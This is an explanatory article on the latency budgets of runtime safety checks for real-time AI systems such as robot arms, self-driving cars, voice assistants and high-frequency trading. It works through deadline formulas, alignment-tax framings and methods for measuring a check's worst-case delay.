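# Runtime safety checks for AI systems that must act in real time

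## What makes a runtime safety check hard to afford

A runtime safety check is a test that runs while an AI system is in use and that can stop, replace or undo one of the system's actions. Examples include the filter that screens a chatbot's reply before the user sees it and the speed limiter on a factory robot. Robots, self-driving cars, trading programs and voice assistants have between a few microseconds and a few hundred milliseconds to act on an input, and a check has to run in whatever part of that time the rest of the system doesn't use.

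Suppose a robot arm needs a new command every 20 milliseconds (ms), and its operator adds a language model that checks each command for safety against the current camera image. If each check takes 500 ms (an assumed round figure) and every command must wait for the result, the arm receives two commands a second instead of fifty. It moves in jerks, and each movement is based on a scene that is half a second old. A hand that reached in 300 ms ago would not appear in the image the model checked.

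A robot arm can be short of time even before a safety check is added. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, report that one such model, π0, takes 46 ms for the first stage of its computation alone, and that a larger one, OpenVLA, took 321 ms even after other researchers had tuned it for speed. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives a total of 76 ms for π0 to generate actions, excluding network delay. Engineers work around these delays with action chunks, short sequences of commands that the model outputs at once and the robot carries out in order. According to *Physical AI* (2026), π0 predicts 50 commands at a time and, when running at 50 commands a second, carries out 25 of them before it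 plans again.

Reviewing the whole chunk at once is slightly too slow. Generating and reviewing a chunk takes 576 ms, and by then the first 28 of its 50 commands are already past due. The remaining 22 cover 440 ms of movement, but reviewing the next chunk takes 500 ms, so the arm runs out of approved commands. A reviewer that took 400 ms would keep up, provided that the model generated the next chunk in the meantime. Even then, the arm would act on camera images between about 0.5 and 0.9 seconds old. This delay is easy to miss when the command rate is high. *Physical AI* describes a milder case in which the model takes 100 ms and the robot still moves every 20 ms, but on observations that are 100, 120, 140 ms old and so on through the chunk.

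### Latency, deadlines and budgets

Latency is the time between an input and the system's response to it. The deadline is the latest moment at which that response is still useful or safe. The latency budget is the time available before the deadline, and sensing, computing, checking and acting must all fit within it. If π0 had to run again for each command, the model alone would take almost four times the arm's 20 ms budget, leaving no time for a check.

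Whether a check fits depends more on its tail latency, the delay in the slowest cases, such as the slowest 1% (the 99th percentile), than on its average latency. Suppose a check usually takes 5 ms but takes 60 ms in the slowest 1% of cases. In a 20 ms loop, which issues fifty commands a second, that check would overrun about once every two seconds on average.

A blocking check must pass before an action takes effect, so its latency adds directly to the system's own. A parallel check, also called asynchronous monitoring, runs while the system keeps acting. It doesn't delay the action, but a bad action may be under way or finished by the time the check returns a result. Both kinds need a fallback, a simpler behaviour that the system switches to when a check fails or doesn't return a result in time. If the designer doesn't specify a fallback, the system's behaviour depends on how the controller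 was written. A robot arm, for example, might freeze or repeat its last command.

Deadlines also differ in what happens when the system misses them. Missing a hard deadline is a failure, as when a command to brake arrives after the collision. An answer that misses a soft deadline is less useful but still worth something, like a voice assistant's reply after an awkward pause. For a soft deadline, it can be reasonable to accept an occasional slow check and weigh the average delay against the harm the check prevents. For a hard deadline, even the slowest checks must finish in time, because each one that doesn't causes a failure or a switch to the fallback.

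Many systems have both hard and soft deadlines. A self-driving car has a hard deadline for braking and a soft one for choosing a route. When a robot runs actions in chunks, the deadline for the next chunk can change from soft to hard. A late chunk only makes the robot somewhat less responsive while it still has approved commands to run, but the deadline becomes hard once those run out.

### Four settings

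The time available varies by several orders of magnitude across the main settings. The figures below are rough and depend on the system.

In automated trading, the fastest firms compete over microseconds (millionths of a second), and an order that arrives just after a rival's may miss the price. Slower strategies leave milliseconds or far more for a safety check, so a delay that would ruin one of the fastest firms can have no noticeable effect on a slower one.

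A robot control system has milliseconds to tens of milliseconds to produce each command. The low-level controller that keeps the joints steady often runs faster than the model that decides where the hand should go, so a single robot can have several deadlines.

Driving allows somewhat more time, from tens of milliseconds for steering corrections to a few tenths of a second for reacting to an obstacle. A car at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres in half a second.

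In spoken conversation, human habit limits how long a safety check can take. People leave gaps of a few tenths of a second between turns, and a voice assistant that stays silent much longer seems not to have heard. People tolerate longer delays in written chat, especially if the first words appear quickly.

### Two costs of delay

Black and colleagues write that slow generation by a language model annoys the user, while slow generation by a robot can mean spilling hot coffee in someone's lap instead of handing it to them. A safety check that delays a robot can therefore cause the kind of harm it is there to prevent.

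*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on vision-language-action models and defences against them, points out that a safety step that adds latency can make a correct decision ineffective when milliseconds count. It also stresses that no content filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool afterwards. Physical harm is often irreversible, so a designer wants to check an action before it happens, but cannot delay it for long because the surroundings keep changing.

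A blocking check does more harm than good when its delay causes more accidents than the check prevents. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in every million of a robot's actions are unsafe and would each cause an accident, and that the reviewer catches 9 of them. Suppose also that the delay turns 20 safe actions into accidents because the robot reacts too late. The check then prevents 9 accidents and causes 20. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 10. This imbalance is possible because the check delays every action but helps only with the rare unsafe ones. A test that measures only the share of unsafe actions caught would give this check a score of 90%.

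The harm a delay does depends on how quickly the surroundings change. Black and colleagues had a two-armed robot light a match while its model ran more than 300 ms behind. They did this by planning each new chunk of commands to continue smoothly from those the robot would carry out in the meantime. A match stays where the robot last saw it, but a child at the roadside may move. A check that adds 300 ms may therefore be acceptable for one robot and too slow for another.

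In trading and conversation, delay mainly loses money or users. A slower order gets a worse price, and users leave a slower assistant for a quicker one. Nobody is physically harmed while a chatbot's reply waits for its filter, so the pressure to drop the check is commercial. However, a trading firm that is slow to cancel its orders also takes on financial risk, and a voice system on an emergency line has a deadline closer to a robot's, because delay there could cause physical harm.

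When a developer rejects a check as too slow, it matters whether the objection is physical or commercial. The developer can test the physical claim in simulation by artificially delaying the robot's commands, with no check running, and counting the accidents. The commercial claim may be just as true, but it depends on what customers and competitors do, which a rule binding every competitor could change, although no rule could change how far a car travels in half a second.

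In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 61 robot defences up to August 2026 and found them clustered at the level of individual actions and of runtime protection, where time is shortest. They also list the conflict between real-time constraints and strong semantic verification as an open problem. Semantic verification means checking what an action amounts to in its context, as the language-model reviewer on the arm does.

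### The alignment tax and competitiveness

The AI safety term "alignment tax" can describe costs like these, though writers developed it mostly with other costs in mind. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it pursue what people intend), compared with an unaligned one. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: finding ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate, and reducing it, by advancing methods that are easier to align or making existing methods easier to align. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* describes the worst case, in which aligning the system eliminates all of its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. The 500 ms blocking reviewer comes close to this worst case for the arm.

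Christiano's remedies work differently for traders and robots. Traders lose to faster rivals, so coordination could remove much of the disadvantage by requiring all of them to run the same check. Coordination between firms doesn't help a robot catch a falling cup, because the cup falls just as fast. The robot's operator can accommodate the check only by having the machine do less, for instance by moving more slowly. Reducing the tax itself, by shortening the delay, helps in both settings, but only up to a point. Black and colleagues point out that techniques for speeding up a large model cannot reduce its running time below that of one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. A check that uses a large model has the same limit.

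In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) evaluates each proposal on training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished product would satisfy the uses that people want advanced AI for, which depends on the use. In one proposal, microscope AI, humans study what a model has learned and then make the decisions themselves. Hubinger thinks this might work for a small number of large decisions, but he doubts it would work for fine motor control, or for low-level decisions so numerous that using a human would be too expensive.

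The reviewer fits this pattern. Its operator can use an existing language model, so it requires no training, and it leaves the robot's own model unchanged, so the robot remains as capable. The delay it adds may not show up in benchmark scores. Black and colleagues describe the standard simulation benchmarks for robots as quasi-static, meaning that little changes while the model computes, and they built twelve fast-moving tasks in which delay affects performance. A developer could truthfully report that the reviewer left training cost and benchmark scores unchanged, and then remove it in the first week of deployment because the delay had made the arm useless.

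Latency is easy to overlook in these classifications. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) does include it, counting speed as part of performance and the expense of running a system as part of cost. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes, the last being the time needed to get a model ready for release. He proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra computing needed to recover lost performance, so a system that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%.

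That measure can miss delay altogether. Generating two answers side by side on separate processors takes hardly longer than generating one, so a 100% tax may not delay the user. Conversely, sending data to a distant server and back uses almost no computing, yet Black and colleagues cite 13 ms of network latency for π0 over a wired connection in perfect conditions. That uses about two thirds of the arm's time budget before a check on the server has begun. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He mentions that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, though he adds that this is only a correlation. No comparable percentage for delay could apply to all four settings, because an extra 10 ms would go unnoticed in a conversation but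 put the fastest kind of trading firm out of business.

### The choices open to a designer

If the 500 ms reviewer is too slow, the designer can replace it with a faster check, such as a fixed limit on the size, speed or force of an action, a geometric test of a planned movement before it starts, or an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model computes). The designer can also keep the slower reviewer without making the action wait for it, either by running it in parallel or, if the action is reversible, by letting the action take effect and undoing it if the verdict is bad. Any of these options needs a fallback for when no verdict arrives. The designer may also be able to extend the deadline, since a slower arm or a longer following distance gives the same check more time to finish.

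## Working out how much time a check may take

To work out how much time a check may take, the designer first finds the deadline, which comes from outside the system: the gap to the car ahead, the distance between a person and a machine, the silence a caller will accept, or the speed of a rival trader. From that the designer subtracts the time the system needs to sense an event, compute a response and carry the response out:

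time for checking = deadline − sensing − computing − actuation

The result is the most time a blocking check may take, including the time to send data to the checker and get a verdict back.

The subtracted times are easy to underestimate. Sensing time includes the wait for the next camera frame, which can add up to 33 ms at 30 frames a second. Actuation time lasts until the brakes grip or the arm has stopped, not just until the command leaves the computer. For a hard deadline, the subtracted times and the check's own delay should all be slow-case figures.

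*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) uses an estimate that a self-driving car must process one camera frame every 33 ms. YOLO v5, an object detector released that year, needed 25.5 ms per frame. That left 7.5 ms for protection against hardware errors, before any safety margin.

The 33 ms in this example is the interval between frames, which is a different limit from the reaction time. With a second processor, the car could check one frame while it analyses the next, so the check could take up to 33 ms without lowering the frame rate. Every response would still arrive later by the full length of the check, and the designer has to fit that delay into the deadline.

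### Driving: from the gap to the response time

For a car following another, the deadline depends on the gap between them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive how large that gap must be. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of reasonable care into rules that engineers can verify. In the worst case it allows for, the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car speeds up until it responds, and the rear car then brakes less hard than the front one until both have stopped. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is at least

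d = vr·ρ + ½aρ² + (vr + aρ)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car might take to begin braking. During that time the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and afterwards it brakes at bmin or harder. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than bmax.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the fourth subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The formula only has to compare where the cars stop because, once their speeds are equal, the front car stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

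Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 3, bmin = 4 and bmax = 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the required gap is 83.2 m (15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, with each term rounded). With 0.6 s it is 88.7 m, so 100 ms of checking adds about 5.5 m. The rear car travels 3 m of that in 100 ms at 30 m/s. Nearly all of the other 2.5 m is needed because the car accelerates for longer and so brakes from a higher speed.

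That acceleration is a worst-case assumption. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that the proof has to cover the worst case because the rear car can behave arbitrarily during the response time. A car whose controller never accelerates when the gap is near the limit could set a to zero, and 100 ms of response time would then add 3 m to the gap it needs.

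The designer finds the time budget by solving the formula for response time. With a gap of 80 m and the original values, the response time may be at most 0.44 s. If we assume that sensing takes 50 ms, perception and planning take 120 ms, and the brakes take 180 ms to grip, the system uses 350 ms and about 90 ms remain for a check. With a gap of 75 m, the response time may be at most 0.35 s, which leaves no time for a check. If the car never accelerated near the limit, the 80 m gap would allow a response time of 0.79 s.

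These calculations depend on braking values that can't be determined by observing the car in front. If bmax were infinite, the fourth term would vanish and the required gap at 0.5 s would grow from 83 to 139 m, as if the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulation to set reasonable values. If a regulator chose a lower bmax, every check would have more time, but front cars would more often brake harder than the rule allows for.

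### What delay did to a simulated car

The distance formula covers braking behind another car, but not how late steering commands can arrive before the car leaves its lane. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car using one camera. Each time it produced a new command, the simulator kept applying the previous one for a set delay of 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 ms. The researchers ran each configuration 12 times, on two routes in each of two towns at three traffic densities.

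With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed its route in 11 or 12 of the 12 runs and had collisions in at most three. At 200 ms it completed at most one route and had collisions in at least 10 runs. Its driving began to break down at about 150 ms, but the completion rate did not always show this. In one configuration at that delay, the car still finished 11 of 12 routes, but it had collisions in 7 runs and crossed lane markings an average of 66.5 times per route, compared with 9.8 at 100 ms.

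A check can't take the full 100 ms, because the simulated delay covers the whole time from sensing to action. If the network takes 60 ms to run, 40 ms is left for everything else, including the check. Three collisions in 12 runs is also a poor standard for "tolerable".

From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands along with the delay, so their results don't separate the two effects. At 200 ms, the car received five new commands a second instead of twenty, and a car with the same delay but more frequent updates might perform better. The network also could not compensate for late commands, whereas Black and colleagues' match-lighting robot worked despite a longer delay because its planner took the delay into account. With only 12 runs per configuration, two simulated towns and no random variation in the delay, the 150 ms threshold is best treated as specific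 to this controller. The sharpness of the drop is the more useful finding, since a designer who measures only small delays could miss it.

Shrinking the driving network to make room for a check can make it drive worse. When Weng and Yun gave the network smaller images and a 50 ms delay, it ran 42 red lights over the 12 runs. With full-size images and a 100 ms delay, it ran 14. Traffic lights are small in the picture, and the network missed more of them when the images were shrunk.

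### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car makers call the deadline for handling a fault the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the same limit for the logic that switches to the backup system in a car that has to keep driving after a failure.

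A designer can treat an unsafe model output as the fault. Suppose a bad command could cause an injury after 400 ms, and the fallback needs 250 ms to stop the machine. Detection may then take at most 150 ms. For a periodic check, detection time includes the wait for the next run. If the check starts every 100 ms and takes 40 ms, a fault that appears just after a run begins can go unnoticed for up to 140 ms, which is within the limit. Starting the check every 120 ms would raise this to 160 ms, which is too slow.

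The fault tolerant time interval wasn't designed for this use. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that a car with neither can still crash because of a bad driving decision. An electronic fault also starts at a definite time, while a misjudged plan may become dangerous only gradually. Even in ordinary use, the end of the interval is uncertain. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), common practice in the car industry records the time of the fault definitively but relies on subjective judgement for when the hazard begins. A 10 ms margin, as in the example above, is therefore too small to rely on.

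The idea also applies to other machinery. Texas Instruments, the chipmaker, likens the interval to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems.

### Robots: the distance to a person

Beside a factory robot, the deadline depends on how far away a person is and how fast that person can reach the danger. ISO 13855 fixes the distance at which a safeguard such as a laser scanner must detect someone approaching. Its older form was S = K·T + C. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, replaced the 2010 text in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula:

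S = K·T + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance, K the speed of approach and T the total time from detection until the machine is safe. DDS, which the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation equates with the old C, is how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakened brakes. K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm, so an extra 100 ms in T adds 16 cm to S for walking and 20 cm for reaching.

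T includes the reaction time of the safety electronics, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Pilz explains that a manufacturer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements. Suppose a scanner detects people 80 cm from an arm, and DDS and Z add up to 16 cm. A person walking toward the arm covers the remaining 64 cm in 400 ms. If the arm needs 250 ms to stop, and the scanner and tolerance account for another 50 ms, that leaves 100 ms for a check that decides whether to stop.

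If the machine itself moves, the 2024 edition adds the distance it travels towards the person. For a mobile robot moving at a steady 1 m/s, 100 ms of delay then adds 26 cm to the required distance. The formula also has a term for possible acceleration while the electronics respond, much as the driving rule does.

The ISO standard behind the rule excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers people aged 14 and over, so it gives no safe distance for a home robot near a toddler. It deals with safeguards such as scanners, pressure-sensitive mats and interlocked guards. A designer who puts a language model in the stopping path can use the rule to calculate how much the model's delay adds to the safe distance, but that calculation alone doesn't make the model an approved safeguard.

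### Robots: how fast the model runs

Computing time varies more than any other entry in a robot's time budget. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-Perf, a tool that estimates the running time of a vision-language-action model from its size and the chip's specifications. For each operation in the network, the tool takes the arithmetic time or the time to move data from memory, whichever is longer, and adds up the results. It estimates that the π0 model takes 52.6 ms on Jetson Thor (a chip that fits inside a robot), 31.1 ms on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card and 3.2 ms on a B100 data-centre chip.

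These are best cases, because the tool assumes that software uses the chip perfectly. Jiang and colleagues compared its predictions with the speed of a version of π0 that other engineers had tuned for the RTX 4090. That version reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed, and less carefully tuned software does worse.

If the model ran again for each of the arm's commands, Jetson Thor would exceed the 20 ms budget even in the best case. A B100 near the robot, connected over WiFi 7, would return an answer in 8.4 ms, leaving 11.6 ms for a check. The same chip takes 27.8 ms over 5G and 273 ms over 4G to a distant data centre, so a slow network can leave no time for a check even when the chip is fast.

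By the same estimates, a learned check built from π0's vision and language parts, giving a yes-or-no verdict in a single pass, would take about 26 ms on Jetson Thor and 2.3 ms on the B100. A larger model would take longer, roughly in proportion to its size. When Jiang and colleagues scaled π0 up to 9.1 billion parameters, a little over three times its original size, Jetson Thor could run it only 3.9 times a second.

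VLA-Perf leaves out cameras and motors. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models (VLAs) with System Identification for Real-Time Robot Control* (2026) gives measurements from one two-armed robot that needs a command every 33 ms. Running the model took 55 ms with three camera images and 71 ms with four. The arm's mechanical response added about 67 ms, and the cameras were out of sync by 5 to 30 ms. Counting only the model's running time would have missed about half of the delay. The company was measuring its own product, and it warns that an overheating graphics chip can shift the figures. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis on robots that send their images to a remote server, found that even the choice of how to crop the images could move the main bottleneck between the network and the graphics chip.

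### What action chunks buy

A reviewer that takes 400 ms per chunk could keep up with the arm's action chunks. Each chunk lasts 1,000 ms, the model needs 76 ms to generate it, and the reviewer handles one chunk at a time. If a review takes c ms, the first 76 + c ms of a chunk have passed by the time it is approved, and the rest must last the c ms it takes to review the next chunk. The arm therefore keeps moving only if 76 + 2c is no more than 1,000, so a review can take at most about 460 ms.

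Longer chunks would allow a slower reviewer while adding little computing time. Jiang and colleagues estimate that raising the chunk from 50 to 250 commands makes a run of π0 on the B100 only 11% longer. At 20 ms per command, the robot would then have five seconds of movement queued.

The observations behind those movements become outdated in the meantime. A person walking at 1.6 m/s has moved 1.6 m from where they were in the camera image that the reviewer approved by the end of a one-second chunk, and 8 m by the end of a five-second chunk. Over the 4G link to a distant data centre, starting new runs of the model before earlier ones finish raises the rate from 3.7 to 50.5 results a second, but each result is still based on an image 273 ms old.

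A slow review of whole chunks therefore suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether the arm is reaching for the right object. Detecting a person who steps in needs a separate check that can interrupt a chunk. The thesis on remote robots includes a modest check of this kind, which monitors the gripper for an empty or slipping grasp. When it detects one, it discards the queued commands, triggers a short recovery movement and requests a new chunk. In trials where people deliberately caused empty grasps, the check raised the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 32% to 100%, with negligible added delay. The check is fast because it reads signals the gripper already produces, so it can't detect a hazard that the gripper doesn't sense.

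### Conversation

For a voice assistant, the nearest guide to the deadline is how quickly people reply to each other, since there is no collision to avoid. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) measured the gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the mean gap was 208 ms, with averages for individual languages ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. The review *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found a shorter mean of 59 ms.

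People can't plan a sentence in the roughly 200 ms between turns in a conversation. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that producing speech takes over 600 ms, and infer that listeners predict when the other person's turn will end and prepare their answer while that person is still talking. An assistant that waits for silence and only then generates, checks and starts speaking its reply can match the human gap only if these steps together take about 200 ms.

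The deadline is soft, and the designer has to choose it, ideally by testing with users, rather than treat 200 ms as a cut-off. These studies measured how quickly people reply to each other, not how long they will wait for a machine, and the Danish average is more than twice the overall one. In a hypothetical example, the designer chooses 800 ms, and the assistant needs 250 ms to be sure the user has finished and 350 ms to produce its first words, which leaves 200 ms for a check. An assistant that prepares its answer early, as people do, has more time to spare.

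### Trading

In the fastest trading, the deadline is the moment a rival's order arrives. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied races in which several firms react to the same public signal and try to trade at, or cancel, the same outdated price. It used London Stock Exchange message records, which include the losers' failed attempts as well as the winner's order. Each FTSE 100 stock had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (µs). The average was 79 µs, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

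Recent data show activity on a similar timescale. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds a peak at about 29 µs in the distribution of times between events at an exchange. It attributes almost all of that time to the exchange's own round trip, because fast trading systems decide in a few microseconds. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago exchange group CME, finds gaps of the same order as those in the London races. Races are its leading explanation, but this is unproven because CME's public data omit failed attempts.

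If rivals respond in 5 µs and a firm's own system needs 4 µs (assumed figures), a check can take at most 1 µs. With a 10 µs check, the firm would lose most of the common short races, though not necessarily the longer ones.

Unlike a collision, a lost race has a small, known cost, about £2 on average. NBER counts 71,000 races a day across the FTSE 350, which comes to roughly £140,000 a day for all firms together. A check that lost one firm 1,000 races a day would cost it about £2,000 a day, which the firm can weigh against the losses from bad orders that the check would stop. Across share markets worldwide, however, Aquilina and colleagues estimate the stakes at about $5 billion a year. The top six firms account for over 80% of race wins and losses, so the pressure to remove a microsecond falls mainly on them.

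### The four budgets compared

The table's deadlines for driving and the robot come from the distance rules above, and the other two come from the assumed targets. The time used before the check is an assumption in all four cases, and a designer should replace it with a measurement. The 500 ms language-model reviewer is too slow to serve as a blocking check in any of them.

| Setting | Deadline | Used before the check | Left for a check | What changes it most |
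|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 30 m/s, 80 m behind another | 440 ms | 350 ms | about 90 ms | The gap: at 75 m nothing is left |
| Robot arm, person detected at 80 cm | 400 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms | The arm's stopping time |
| Voice assistant, 800 ms of silence allowed | 800 ms | 600 ms | 200 ms | How much silence users accept |
| Fastest trading, rivals respond in 5 µs | 5 µs | 4 µs | 1 µs | The speed of rivals |

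## Measuring a check's delay, misses and false alarms

If a car has 90 ms left for a check, one that takes 60 ms on average is fast enough only if its slowest runs also finish within 90 ms, measured on the car's own computer while the driving software is running.

### Timing a check under load

The clock should start when the check's input becomes available and stop when the controller receives the verdict, so that the measured delay includes data transfer and time spent waiting for a free processor. Graphics chips work in the background, so a timer that stops when the program hands over the job can miss most of the computation.

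The test should also start checks as often as the deployed system will, even if the previous check hasn't finished. Suppose a check that runs fifty times a second stalls once for 500 ms. In deployment, about 25 checks come due during the stall, and nearly all of them are late. A test program that waits for each result before starting the next check records only one slow case, so the 99th-percentile delay it reports may look fine.

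A useful report gives the mean delay, the 99th percentile, the slowest case and the number of runs. With 100 runs, the 99th percentile depends on only one or two measurements. By a common statistical rule, if none of N independent runs is late, the true rate of late runs could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence), which is one in a thousand after 3,000 runs with none late.

Other software on the same machine can greatly change the result. In *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots*, Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues flew a simulated drone through a forest while one to ten other programs competed for its graphics chip. Each program ran another copy of the drone's neural network 15 times a second. Under the default Linux scheduler, steering decisions came later and crashes per hour rose markedly as the researchers added programs. With TimeWall,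 a system that reserves regular time slices on the processors and the graphics chip for the flight software, the crash rate stayed roughly stable. It was slightly higher than under the default scheduler when few programs were competing, because the flight software could run only in its own slices.

The drone results come from about an hour of simulated flight at each load, but they matter for anyone adding a learned check. A check as large as the drone's network would compete with the model it checks if both ran on the same chip. Even a fast check may slow the model down, so the designer has to time the model with and without it.

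Ali and colleagues note that people often mistake "real-time" for "real-fast". A real-time system guarantees that work finishes by its deadline even in the worst case. By that standard, a slower check with a steady running time can be the better choice.

### Bounds on the slowest case

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on a given machine. Engineers can estimate it by static analysis, which uses the program's code and a model of the hardware, or by measuring many runs. Both methods are difficult to apply to driving software because its running time varies with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running, as Yano and Azumi (2026) explain in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*. A single fixed bound is far too pessimistic, while the slowest measured time plus a safety margin can be shorter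 than the true worst case.

A probabilistic bound limits how often a run may exceed a given time. For example, no more than one run in 10 million may take over 40 ms. The designer can then compare that rate with the failure rate the system can tolerate.

Few tests are long enough to observe a delay that occurs once in 10 million runs, so engineers often extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They take the slowest run from each of many batches, fit a curve to those values and extend it to rarer cases. The estimate depends heavily on the curve. Suppose that 1 run in 100 takes over 15 ms and 1 in 1,000 takes over 20 ms. If each further tenfold drop in frequency adds another 5 ms, 1 run in 10 million takes over 40 ms. If each drop instead multiplies the time by 4/3, which also fits the step from 15 to 20 ms, the estimate is about 63 ms. With a 50 ms deadline, the choice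 of curve would determine whether the check passes.

*Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that considering only one of the theory's three families of curve can give unsafe estimates. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) says that measured running times often violate the theory's assumptions. For example, the running times of a chip that slows down as it heats up don't all come from the same distribution.

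Yano and Azumi recommend separating delay that depends on the scene from delay that is random. If a check takes 1 ms for each person in view, it takes 80 ms whenever 80 people are in view. Over a month of driving, that delay may occur in only one cycle in a thousand, but outside a stadium it occurs in every cycle. The designer should therefore time the check in the busiest scenes the system may encounter and report those results separately.

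### When every part is on time and the whole is late

A system can respond too late even if each of its parts meets its deadline. Yano and Azumi describe a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which one timer starts perception every 100 ms and another starts control every 30 ms. In a simplified example, suppose control uses the perception result directly and each stage finishes just before its next start. If an event occurs just after perception starts, and the perception result then arrives just after control starts, the system can take almost 260 ms to respond.

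If a pedestrian steps out just after perception has started, the next run starts nearly 100 ms later and takes another 100 ms. If the result just misses the start of control, it waits nearly 30 ms, and control then takes 30 ms to compute a command. The command comes up to 260 ms after the pedestrian stepped out, although neither stage was late. A check that needs 5 ms but runs between the two stages on its own 20 ms timer could add as much as 25 ms. Starting the check as soon as perception finishes would avoid most of that delay.

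If the designer knows the probability distribution of each stage's delay, convolution can combine these into a distribution for the whole chain. For each possible total delay, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of stage delays that produce that total. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) lists convolution among the methods for analysing response times. In its simple form, the calculation assumes that the delays are independent. Stages that share a graphics chip tend to be slow at the same moments, so the calculation can understate how often the whole chain is late.

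### SENTIL on the road

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports a road test that gives most of these timing figures for a runtime check. The tool it presents compares a system's signals with written rules, or specifications, while the system runs. Some rules are plain limits, such as a minimum distance to obstacles. Others concern probabilities, such as a 99% chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds. To check these, the tool uses a model of sensor noise to generate many possible versions of the current readings, then counts how many satisfy the rule.

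Quansah and Bonnah installed SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer costing about $55, in the boot of an autonomous car. The car covered 87 km in two hours on city roads and highways. Sensor data arrived 85 times a second, which gave SENTIL 11.76 ms to evaluate all 60 specifications. It took 9.57 ms on average over 612,000 cycles, with a 99th percentile of 10.71 ms and a maximum of 11.09 ms, so it never missed the deadline.

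The slowest cycle took only 16% longer than the average one. The tool keeps only the past readings that could still affect a rule, so the work per reading stays about the same on average in light and heavy traffic. It also ran on a separate computer, where the driving software couldn't slow it down. However, the slowest cycle left only 0.67 ms to spare, enough for about three more specifications at that cycle's average of 0.18 ms each. After two hours without a missed deadline, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5 misses an hour by the 3/N rule.

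The specifications cover lane keeping, following distance, acceleration, predicted collision probability and confidence in the combined sensor data. They don't check whether the car has perceived its surroundings correctly. SENTIL works from objects the perception software has already detected, so if that software misses a pedestrian, SENTIL may not detect any violation.

The road timings also cover only the monitoring cycle, not the sensing and perception before it or any braking afterwards. In a separate simulator test with 500 readings a second, SENTIL's 99th percentile time was 1.83 ms, within a 2 ms deadline. However, the full path from sensor measurement to detected violation, including data transfer, averaged 2.1 ms.

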